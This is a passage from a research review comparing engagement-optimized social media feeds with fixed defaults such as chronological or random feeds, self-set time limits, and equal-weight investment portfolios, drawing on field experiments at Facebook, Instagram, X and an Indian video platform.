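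To see whether the same thing happens on a real platform, the researchers compared two Facebook systems. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll through without much thought. People You May Know suggests new friends. In a separate survey, 300 users reported more deliberation about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, on all nine measures. Interviewers watched over a shared screen as 662 American users rated the personal posts among the first 60 in their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Users gave similar ratings to posts by friends of their own race and of other races. But among posts that users rated equally, News Feed placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher. In India, the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims and found a gap of 1.11 positions. They detected no such gap in the friend suggestions in either country, although the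 Indian sample of 200 was too small to rule out a moderate one.

This pattern fits the theory that systems make larger errors about what people intend when they learn from more automatic behaviour. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't isolate the cause, because the two systems differ in other ways. The ratings also weren't equivalent, since users rated friend suggestions by how familiar the person was, not how much they wanted the suggestion.

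A biased ranking can also add to its users' own bias, because people tend to choose from the top of a list. Among 104 of the Facebook users, friends from their own group wrote 44.7% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that News Feed showed, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The Facebook audit had no newest-first or random feed for comparison, but a third laboratory experiment included a randomly ordered list as a default. Participants who chose from that list favoured their own group less than those whose list was ordered by a system trained on hurried choices. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive.

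Ranking by stated preference would have shown people more from other racial or religious groups on Facebook, but on Twitter it showed them less from the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose. If so, a system that learned only from careful choices would still reproduce this preference.

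## Field experiments that replaced ranking with chronological or random feeds

Milli and colleagues asked people to rate single posts, whereas three large trials changed the feed itself for weeks or months. The first showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for three months. The second switched X users from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed and vice versa. The third gave users of an Indian video platform posts chosen more or less at random.

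### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment conducted with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The researchers randomly assigned consenting users either to the usual ranked feed or to one that showed the newest posts first. The sample included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, through the US presidential election and its aftermath. The researchers invited participants to complete five surveys and share their activity on and off the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

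People on the newest-first feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than people on the ranked feed. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) compares both groups with the average monthly user in the United States. The ranked group spent 73% more time per day than that average, and the newest-first group spent 37% more (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). The Tech Policy Press primer incorrectly gives the drop as 73%, which is how much more time the ranked group spent than the average user.

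The center's figures also show how the content of the feeds changed:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change under newest-first | Average share of Instagram feed | Change under newest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

The 68.8% rise is from a small base, so it amounts to fewer than two extra posts in every hundred. The fall in uncivil posts on Facebook is slightly smaller in absolute terms. Facebook users with the newest-first feed also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The default feed was therefore more civil than the ranked feed, but its sources were less reliable. Which feed was better overall depends on how much a reader minds incivility compared with unreliable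 sources.

The default may also have had a poor pool of posts to draw from. An expert commenting in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that people join groups and follow pages expecting the posts to be filtered. Facebook's newest-first feed shows all of those posts in one stream, with no penalty for accounts that post very often. The default might have been better on a service whose users had chosen what to follow with a newest-first feed in mind.

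After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in issue polarization, affective polarization (dislike of the other party and its supporters), political knowledge or other key attitudes. The project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, suggested that this might be because three months was too short, the platforms had already been around for years, or people have other sources of information.

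*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* describes another experiment from the same election, which cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70%. It also had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of such content. This makes the earlier null result less surprising, because if a cut that large doesn't show up in surveys, a rise of one or two posts in a hundred probably won't either.

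### Emergency changes to the ranked feed

The ranked feed in this trial differed from Facebook's ordinary one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, report that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking around the election to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. University College Dublin's *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024) dates the changes from around the start of November 2020 until March 2021, which would mean they were in force for more than half of the trial. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that another ranking system might have given different results, but they did not report that the ranking changed during the trial.

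Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. They found that the share of those views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the trial. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the gap between the two feeds.

A rough calculation suggests that the gap would shrink but not disappear. If the changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole trial and didn't affect the newest-first feed, then newest-first order would have shown about 28% more untrustworthy content than the ordinary ranking, instead of 69% more (1.688 × 0.76 = 1.28). If the cut applied only from 3 November, the figure would be about 46%. The changes would have needed to cut untrustworthy content by 41% throughout the trial to close the gap. That is possible, because Bagchi and colleagues note that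 a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the effect. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and the dates when most of the 63 changes took effect aren't public.

The objection also weakens the null result on attitudes. People on an unusually clean ranked feed ended up with much the same attitudes as people on a chronological feed, but this doesn't establish how the ordinary ranking affects attitudes.

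Meta replied, in a statement quoted by University College Dublin, that it "did not have the right to pre publication approval". That addresses who controlled the paper, but not the problem that the ranking changed partway through. Critics have since extended the argument to the project's other papers. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two of the academics who led one of those papers, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

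Bagchi and colleagues also conclude that if Meta could reduce untrustworthy news this much by adjusting its algorithm, a ranked feed can do better than a chronological one on this measure when the company wants it to. They cite reporting that some Facebook employees believed the company dropped the safeguards to boost growth.

### Switching ranking on and off at X

Everyone in the Facebook trial was already used to a ranked feed, so it could only test what happens when ranking stops. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when ranking starts. In 2023 X users could choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a newest-first feed of the accounts they followed ("Following"). The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, asked which feed they already used, and randomly assigned each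 person to one of the two for about seven weeks between July and September.

Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the newest-first feed and 3,759 on the ranked one. The researchers worked independently of X and paid participants to keep to their assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with asterisks marking those significant at the 5% level.

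| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Among people who started on the newest-first feed, 25.2% of those who moved to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Splitting the sample by party suggests that Republicans and independents account for the shift and that Democrats' views hardly changed.

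Turning ranking off did not reverse the change in views. The group that tested this was three times as large as the other group, so a shortage of participants does not explain the result.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the newest-first ones. Ranked feeds also had more posts from political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%) and fewer from news organizations (11.3% compared with 26.7%). People who had ranking switched on began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. By the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on newest-first order.

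Those follows also changed the newest-first feed. Among participants who had started on that feed, those who spent the seven-week trial on ranking would afterwards have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in it than those who had not. Someone who leaves the ranked feed therefore returns to a different default from the one they had before, and people who had used ranking for years before the trial would notice little change in the accounts that mattered most to them. The same mechanism could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes on Facebook and Instagram.

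Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, describe the general problem as hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as its present conditions. They imagine testing the language app Duolingo by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users would keep nearly all their fluency, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the app had taught them nothing.

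However, the two groups of X users differed initially. Ranking was X's default, so people on the newest-first feed had deliberately chosen it. They were slightly older, were more often college graduates, and used X more for news. Reweighting the groups to match on these characteristics left the results unchanged. But Gauthier and colleagues accept that people who seek out a setting may differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control, and may respond differently to the same posts. The data on follows make the account mechanism plausible but don't rule out this explanation.

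Each result is also specific to one platform at one time. Showing the newest posts first increased political content on Facebook but reduced it on X, from 50.2% of posts to 46.5%. Each trial compared a default with the ranking the company used that year, and X's ranking may partly reflect its owner's preferences.

A shift in opinion isn't necessarily a loss, since people may endorse on reflection a view they first met through a recommended account. Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing or affective polarization, although a separate trial that moved hostile posts up or down X's ranked feed did affect affective polarization. But the shift does show that ranking is hard to undo, because a platform that tries an optimizer and then returns to its old rule won't necessarily get the old feed back.

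### Random posts on an Indian video platform

A newest-first feed still depends on past ranking, which influenced whom the user follows. Random selection from the whole platform avoids this. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested it on TipTop, the paper's name for a TikTok-like Indian service with about 200 million users. Its users rarely follow one another, and most watch without posting. Starting in February 2023, about 2 million randomly chosen users received random posts while 6 million kept the personalized ranking. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms and conditions but did not know about this one, which avoids the bias of studying volunteers.

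TipTop's ranking represents each user as a list of numbers, learned from past behaviour, and uses it to predict which posts the user will engage with. For the treated users, the platform replaced this list with random numbers drawn from around the average of the control group, so they received roughly what an average user would get, with random variation. The default in this trial removed personalization, but the feed was not fully random because it kept some of what the ranking had learned about users in general.

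Kalra's analysis covers 231,814 Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. A Google classifier scored each post's toxicity from 0 to 1, and Kalra counted posts scoring above 0.2 as toxic. The main concern was abuse of India's Muslim minority. The classifier also picks up other abuse, such as sexist posts, so Kalra repeated the analysis on political posts, where most of the toxic material was anti-Muslim.

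In the first month, users on the ranked feed viewed 19 toxic posts on average. Users on the random feed viewed 27% fewer. They also spent 35% less time on the platform, about four and a half hours instead of seven, and viewed 14% fewer posts of any kind. If the mix of posts had stayed the same, toxic views would also have fallen by 14%, so about half of the reduction came from people viewing fewer posts.

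The random feed affected users in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. Kalra divided users into fifths by how much of their earlier feed had been toxic. In the most exposed fifth, ranked-feed users viewed 38 toxic posts in the month and random-feed users viewed 49% fewer. In the least exposed fifth, ranked-feed users viewed 10 and random-feed users viewed 13. A feed that isn't personalized moves everyone toward the average, so it protects people whose ranked feed is worse than average but shows others toxic posts that the ranking algorithm had learned to filter out.

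Sharing changed less than viewing. Users on the random feed shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they were 18% more likely to share the ones they saw. Kalra gives the example of someone who would have seen five toxic posts and shared two. On the random feed, this person sees two and shares one, so the sharing rate rises from 40% to 50% even though the number of shares halves. The increase in the sharing rate was largest among users who had previously seen the most toxic content.

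Kalra takes this as evidence that tastes are fixed and that people seek out what the feed no longer offers. Treated users did search more, but searches produced only about 0.01% of the posts people viewed, as Kalra acknowledges, so searching can't explain much of the increase. People may want to share a few toxic posts and become less choosy when they see fewer. In a survey of more than 8,000 users after the trial, political attitudes did not differ between the groups, and the estimates rule out a difference of five percentage points.

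The most exposed users also cut their use of TipTop the most, viewing 23% fewer posts, and they reported spending more time on other platforms. They may have seen some toxic content there instead, so their total exposure could have fallen by much less than 49%, or not at all.

### What lower use says about what people want

People used Facebook, Instagram and TipTop less when ranking stopped, and used X more when ranking began. Kalra interprets the drop in use as a sign that people value personalization because it saves them the effort of finding posts they like. The expert comment in Tech Policy Press likewise treats newest-first order as an unreasonable alternative, partly because it "makes users like their content less".

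Time spent is a revealed preference, though, and much of it may come from impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Two people might each spend 60 minutes a day on a ranked feed but only 48 after switching to a newest-first one. One misses the other 12 minutes, which went on posts from friends, while the other used to regret them every evening. Both changes would appear as the same 20% drop in the platform's records and in a research paper.

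The trials give limited evidence on whether more use means a better feed. TipTop users who had been least exposed to toxic posts saw more of them on the random feed but did not view fewer posts overall. If those posts were unwelcome, which seems likely given what these users had watched before, use can stay level while a feed gets worse. On X, people became more engaged when ranking was switched on, but their wellbeing did not detectably change. The extra engagement apparently did them little good or harm, though general wellbeing is a blunt measure of a change to one app. The X result fits the week-long trials by Wang and colleagues, in which heavier use didn't bring higher satisfaction.

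People on the newest-first feeds in the Meta trial also moved to other platforms, according to Tech Policy Press. They may have wanted a ranked feed and found one elsewhere, or they may just as easily have been continuing a habit on another platform. In the second case, the default did not fail its users, but a default on a single platform could do little for them.

Choosing a feed setting takes more thought than scrolling, so it may be a better guide to what users want on reflection. About 24% of the participants in the X trial had switched to the newest-first feed before the trial began, and they used X more often than the rest. The other 76% are harder to interpret because ranking was the preset, and many may never have considered changing it. But at least a sizeable minority of regular users had looked at both feeds and preferred the newest-first one.

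Asking people on each feed how they felt and what they would pay to keep it would give better evidence. Kalra's 2023 trial registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, lists wellbeing and digital addiction among the survey outcomes, and its summary mentions willingness to pay for personalization. The main findings published in 2025 concern use, toxic content and attitudes instead.

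Even these questions can mislead if researchers ask them too early. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short trials to a two-week study of people quitting smoking. Participants would be irritable and heavier, and a naive reader would conclude that smoking improves mood. Someone who has just lost a familiar feed may likewise be dissatisfied at first and may feel differently after six months.

### When only a few users change feeds

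Nearly everyone outside these trials stayed on a ranked feed, including the people who wrote the posts. A participant with a newest-first feed still sees posts that friends found through ranking and shared. The usual analysis of a trial assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which treatment other people receive, which isn't true on a social network. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to an experiment on a power grid. If researchers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid goes dark, including the control group. The two groups look alike in both cases, so the trial appears to show that demand doesn't cause blackouts.

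To avoid the problem, researchers would have to assign whole clusters of connected people to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no trial that had done so. TipTop comes closest to avoiding the problem because its users hardly interact with each other.

A trial on a small fraction of users can't detect how a platform-wide change would affect what people post, because the people who post are still writing for everyone else. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that measured a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. If every user moved to a newest-first feed, hostile posts might lose some of their reach, and politicians might write fewer of them. Kalra treated only 1% of TipTop's users and regards leaving posters' incentives unchanged as a strength, since this isolates how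 viewers respond, but it also means the results don't show what would happen if the whole platform switched to random feeds.

The missing effect could also count against the default. Newest-first order rewards frequent posting. If the news agency that filled 82% of a feed in the earlier example doubled its output, it would fill 90%. It has little reason to do this for a few thousand trial participants, but it would have a strong reason if every feed were newest-first.

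Simulations can change the feed for every user on a platform at once. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users. A language model played each user according to a profile based on an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. In the basic version, a user's timeline held five posts from followed accounts and five from other accounts, which the program chose by how often users had reposted them. In the chronological version, the program chose the second five by recency.

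Attention became much more equal. The Gini coefficient of followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and approaches 1 when one account has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51, and the most popular account averaged 56 followers instead of 203. Users still overwhelmingly followed people from their own party. The link between users' partisanship and the followers and reposts they received, which was weak in the basic version, grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are unremarkable.

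This result suggests that a default can have unwelcome effects across a whole network, but it leaves the question of incentives open. The share of actions that were new posts fell only slightly, from 47.4% to 46.1%, and the reported outcomes cover who gained followers and reposts, not whether users began to write differently because different posts succeeded. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point, partly because it is hard to check language-model users against real ones.

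The simulation by Pisani and colleagues is more closely tied to real behaviour, because they fitted it to Italian Twitter data, and its results are more favourable to newest-first feeds. When every user switched to such a feed, people spread their retweets over more of the prominent accounts, and the audiences of those accounts overlapped more. Each user also made about 1.5 fewer retweets per month. Segregation fell in every run when all users switched, and in 86% of runs when only a tenth did. This doesn't directly contradict Larooij and Törnberg, who measured whether users follow members of their own party, not whether prominent accounts share an audience. But Pisani and colleagues took the posts of politicians and news outlets as given, so their model leaves out any change in what those accounts would publish.

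Simulated users can at least predict the direction of some effects. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports a test with 13,835 simulated users who saw real Twitter posts. Adding verified news to their feeds raised their engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study with people. But the simulated users reacted to existing posts, so the match is little evidence of how authors would adapt to a new feed.

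## Fixed rules: usage limits set in advance and equal-weight portfolios

Like newest-first order, a daily time limit is a fixed rule, but it caps how long people spend on a feed instead of changing which posts they see. Users choose the limit themselves, before they open the feed. Investors who split their money equally among the available assets also follow a fixed rule, and it has held up well against elaborate optimizers, though for a different reason.

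### Time limits that people set for themselves

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use. An Android app called Phone Dashboard recorded their screen time from spring to summer 2020. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for 153 minutes a day at the start.

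A randomly chosen 60% of participants could set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some could extend the limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and one group could not extend it. A survey walked participants through setting limits and encouraged them to choose ones that matched their own ideal, but the researchers did not pay anyone to set them.

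About 89% of people set a limit tight enough to bind at some point, and 78% still had one more than three weeks after the last survey. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and the effect was still 19 minutes in the final week. If people had kept strictly to their limits, use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day. The difference comes mainly from people extending their limits, probably sometimes because they lapsed and sometimes for good reasons they had not foreseen. People spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other phone apps, for which they had been less likely to set limits.

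Allcott and colleagues infer self-control problems from the gap between what people choose in advance and what they do. In their model, a person values x hours of use at u(x) when planning ahead, but acts as if the value were u(x) + γx when the time comes, where γ is the strength of temptation. Someone with γ = 0 has no reason to restrict their future use, so setting a binding limit is evidence of temptation. Participants also gave up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three more weeks. People without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even after a reminder of their recent use, which suggests they were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

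A separate, randomly assigned payment measured habit. For three weeks, a quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and they were still using the apps 19 minutes less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three after that. From these figures the researchers estimate that an extra minute of daily use now adds about 0.34 minutes in the next three-week period and 0.10 in the one after. All the later effects add up to about 0.49. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes in their first three weeks, so removing temptation permanently would eventually cut it by

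24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

which is 31% of the initial 153 minutes. This is the share of use that Allcott and colleagues attribute to self-control problems.

The measured 16% is more reliable than the modelled 31%. The model implies that the effect of limits should grow as habits weaken, but in the experiment it shrank slightly, perhaps because people lost some motivation to use them. Other assumptions probably make the modelled estimate too low. The model assumes, for example, that the limits removed all temptation, although many people extended them. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and limits offered without the guided survey would probably have had smaller effects.

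People with limits reported that their use was closer to their ideal, and they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or use them longer than intended. Their overall wellbeing rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Giving up an app altogether may not raise wellbeing much more. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), cites a newer trial in which five weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a similar index by about 0.05.

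The brief's estimates also show why a limit chosen by each user suits this problem better than a single limit for everyone. Self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that learned from viewing time would treat all those minutes as wanted. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 sets the limit before system 1 has a post to react to. The limit contains very little information about the user, but the user chose it while thinking about what they wanted.

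### Splitting money equally

An investor who wants high returns and low risk can state that objective precisely. In the standard theory, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, the investor chooses portfolio weights w to maximize

w·μ − (γ/2) w·Σw.

Here μ lists the assets' expected returns, Σ contains their variances and covariances, and γ now stands for the investor's dislike of risk. With 25 assets, the investor must estimate 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. The equal-weight rule puts 1/N of the money in each of N assets and requires no estimates.

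*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models against equal weights on seven datasets of monthly returns, including US industries, stock-market sectors and national stock indexes. Some models used raw historical estimates. Others pulled extreme estimates toward a common value, ignored expected returns and minimized risk, or banned short selling (betting that an asset will fall). In the main test, the researchers fitted each model to the previous 120 months, recorded its return in the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated.

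No model consistently beat equal weights. The 2006 draft *1/N* gives monthly Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return above the risk-free rate by its standard deviation. The table shows the basic Markowitz model's results on three datasets.

| Dataset | Fitted with hindsight | Fitted to past data only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock-market sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
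| US stocks grouped by size and value, plus four factor portfolios | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The hindsight column shows that some portfolios would have done much better than equal weights, but investors could not have identified them from the data they had. Models that allowed for estimation error did better than the basic model. A version that minimized risk and banned short selling had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights on four of the six datasets reported, but the difference was statistically significant on at most one.

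A two-asset example in the draft shows how a small estimation error can produce extreme portfolio weights. Both assets have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best split is 50–50. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money in that asset and −535% in the other. The portfolio's true expected return is still 8%, but its volatility rises from about 20% to 26%.

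This is worse than the ordinary optimizer's curse because the optimizer can borrow to increase a bet based on an error. The equal-weight rule instead lowers risk by holding all the assets.

### How much data a fitted model needs

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out when the basic model should start to win. If the investor knows the covariances and estimates only the expected returns, the number of months needed is

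M = N / (S*² − S_eq²),

where S* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio and S_eq that of equal weights. With values typical of the US stock market, 0.15 and 0.12, a 25-asset portfolio needs 25 / (0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months. Estimating the covariances as well raises the requirement. The paper's rounded figures are more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50, or about 250 and 500 years. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

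These figures depend heavily on how good the default is. If the optimal portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and equal weights had 0.20, the formula would give only 208 months for 25 assets. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain why the two ratios are often close. If a single common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks average out, equal weights approach the best Sharpe ratio as the number of assets grows. Yuan and Zhou also find that mixing equal weights with a fitted portfolio beats equal weights alone when there are few assets relative to the months of data.

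*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010), the main published reply, attributes the poor results of optimized portfolios to their inputs. For example, an investor may forecast that cash will beat stocks because it did so for the past five years. Kritzman and colleagues used less erratic inputs to build more than 50,000 optimized portfolios from 13 datasets. For some portfolios, they ignored expected returns and minimized risk. For others, they assumed a constant return for each asset based on a long earlier period, or used all the data accumulated so far. The optimized portfolios significantly outperformed equal-weight ones.

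In a 2025 restatement, they attribute the earlier results to "naïve five-year return extrapolations". That does not quite fit DeMiguel and colleagues' study, whose main results used ten years of data. DeMiguel and colleagues also tried minimizing risk and using all the accumulated data, with much less success than the reply reports. Still, both sides agree that the problem is estimating expected returns. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) likewise finds that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimizing.

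Later data support parts of both positions. In *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original test with returns up to 2023 and subtracted trading costs. More strategies beat equal weights than in the original test, but none did so on every dataset. On the dataset with the four factor portfolios, the basic Markowitz model reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for equal weights, but on US industries it reached only 0.06, against 0.22. An investor who could tell in advance which datasets suit the optimizer would do well to use it there. Otherwise, equal weights are a reasonable choice, though DeMiguel and colleagues propose them as a benchmark rather than a strategy.

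### Estimation error and a wrong objective

The portfolio models optimize for what the investor wants, but they rely on poor estimates, which more data can improve. A feed that maximizes viewing time can have the wrong objective even when its estimates are excellent, and more data won't fix that.

Suppose a reader would on reflection like to spend 30 minutes a day on a feed, and the loss from any other amount is the square of the difference in minutes. A fixed rule closes the feed after 40 minutes, so its loss is always 10² = 100. One learning system sets the limit by averaging the reader's daily answers about how long they would like to spend. These answers are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Another system sets the limit by averaging the time the reader actually spends, which has a mean of 60 minutes and the same standard deviation. After n independent days,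 the expected loss is 400/n for the system that uses answers and 30² + 400/n for the one that uses viewing time.

| Days of data | Fixed 40-minute rule | Learned from answers | Learned from viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 100 | 16 | 916 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.4 | 900.4 |

The fixed rule beats both systems at first. The system that learns from answers catches up after four days, but the one that learns from viewing time never does. A system with a slightly wrong objective can still beat the fixed rule, though. If the reader spent 35 minutes on average, the loss of the system that learns from viewing time would be 25 + 400/n, and it would beat the fixed rule from the sixth day.

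When a default beats an optimizer, testing the optimizer on new data against its own measure can help show why. The Markowitz model does poorly on this test. On the stock-market sectors, its Sharpe ratio was 0.38 with hindsight but 0.08 in months it had not been fitted to. Engagement ranking does well, because people in the field trials used ranked feeds more. If the proxy rises as predicted but people do not report being better off, the objective is more likely to be at fault.

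Varying the amount of data is a more direct test. If the true value people get from the learned objective rises with the sample until it passes the default's, estimation error was the problem. If it levels off below the default's, the objective is wrong. Collecting 250 years of stock returns is impractical, so DeMiguel and colleagues simulated them. With ten assets, the basic model did worse than equal weights given 360 months of data but better given 6,000. Reducing the number of estimates can serve the same purpose as adding data. In *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025) limited the number of assets before optimizing and got better results than when they applied the same methods to all the available assets. Using fewer estimates would not fix a wrong objective, so measuring viewing time for fewer kinds of post would not make it a better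 guide to what a reader wants.

Either test can mislead if conditions change. Old returns may be a poor guide to today's market, so a model with the right objective can keep failing on new data no matter how much history it is fitted to. Gelmini and Uberti found that using all the accumulated data did not make any strategy outperform systematically.

The choices people make in advance provide evidence about the objective, regardless of how well a system predicts. Allcott and colleagues use such choices to distinguish engaging features from addictive ones. Both increase the time people spend, but an engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more use in future, while an addictive one makes them want to restrict it. A platform could test a feature by giving it to a random group of users and checking whether they set looser or tighter limits for the following week than users without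 it.

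## Correcting the objective instead of removing it

When a learned objective is wrong, a platform can keep ranking posts but change what the ranking rewards. It might stop promoting hostile posts, ask users what they want to see, or learn from behaviour that involves some thought. This is the strongest alternative to a default such as a newest-first feed, which ignores everything the platform knows about its users, including what would help them.

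### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Replacing ranking with newest-first order did not measurably change how much people disliked the other political party, either in the Meta trial or at X. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that a narrower change did, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a browser extension to reorder the ranked feeds of 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

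After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. Those participants became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Exposure rose by 23%, and warmth fell by 2.5 degrees. Oddly, these very different changes in exposure had effects of almost equal size. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the trial is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

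Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling the cleaner feed, but a survey after the trial found no lasting difference in emotions. The 2024 preprint reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version later published in *Science*, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

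### Five rankings on three platforms

A one-week study on one platform can't show whether such effects last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, starting in September 2024. They chose two of the rankings themselves and selected the other three through a competition among researchers. The 9,386 volunteers installed a browser extension that sent the top posts in their desktop feeds to a server, which reordered, removed or added posts. The control group kept each platform's own ranking, but its posts passed through the same server with the same half-second delay, so a slower feed can't explain the results.

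| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
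| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts on topics the user followed from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 SD |

Averaged over all five rankings, hostility fell by 0.027 SD. One component of this measure, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, fell by 1.5 degrees. These effects are tiny. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a random member of the Add News group would be less hostile than a random member of the control group about 51% of the time. The average result is significant at the 5% level, but the study had ten primary outcomes, so this one could be due to chance. However, all five estimates are in the same direction, and the shift in warmth is close to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

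The last survey was in January, three to four months after the new rankings began, and only 3,739 participants completed it. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between groups. They expect the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, because they couldn't change feeds on phones and people writing posts had no reason to write differently for a few thousand volunteers.

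Engagement changed little. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. By comparison, a chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth in the Meta trial. A company that rejects a chronological feed for commercial reasons might therefore accept one of these rankings.

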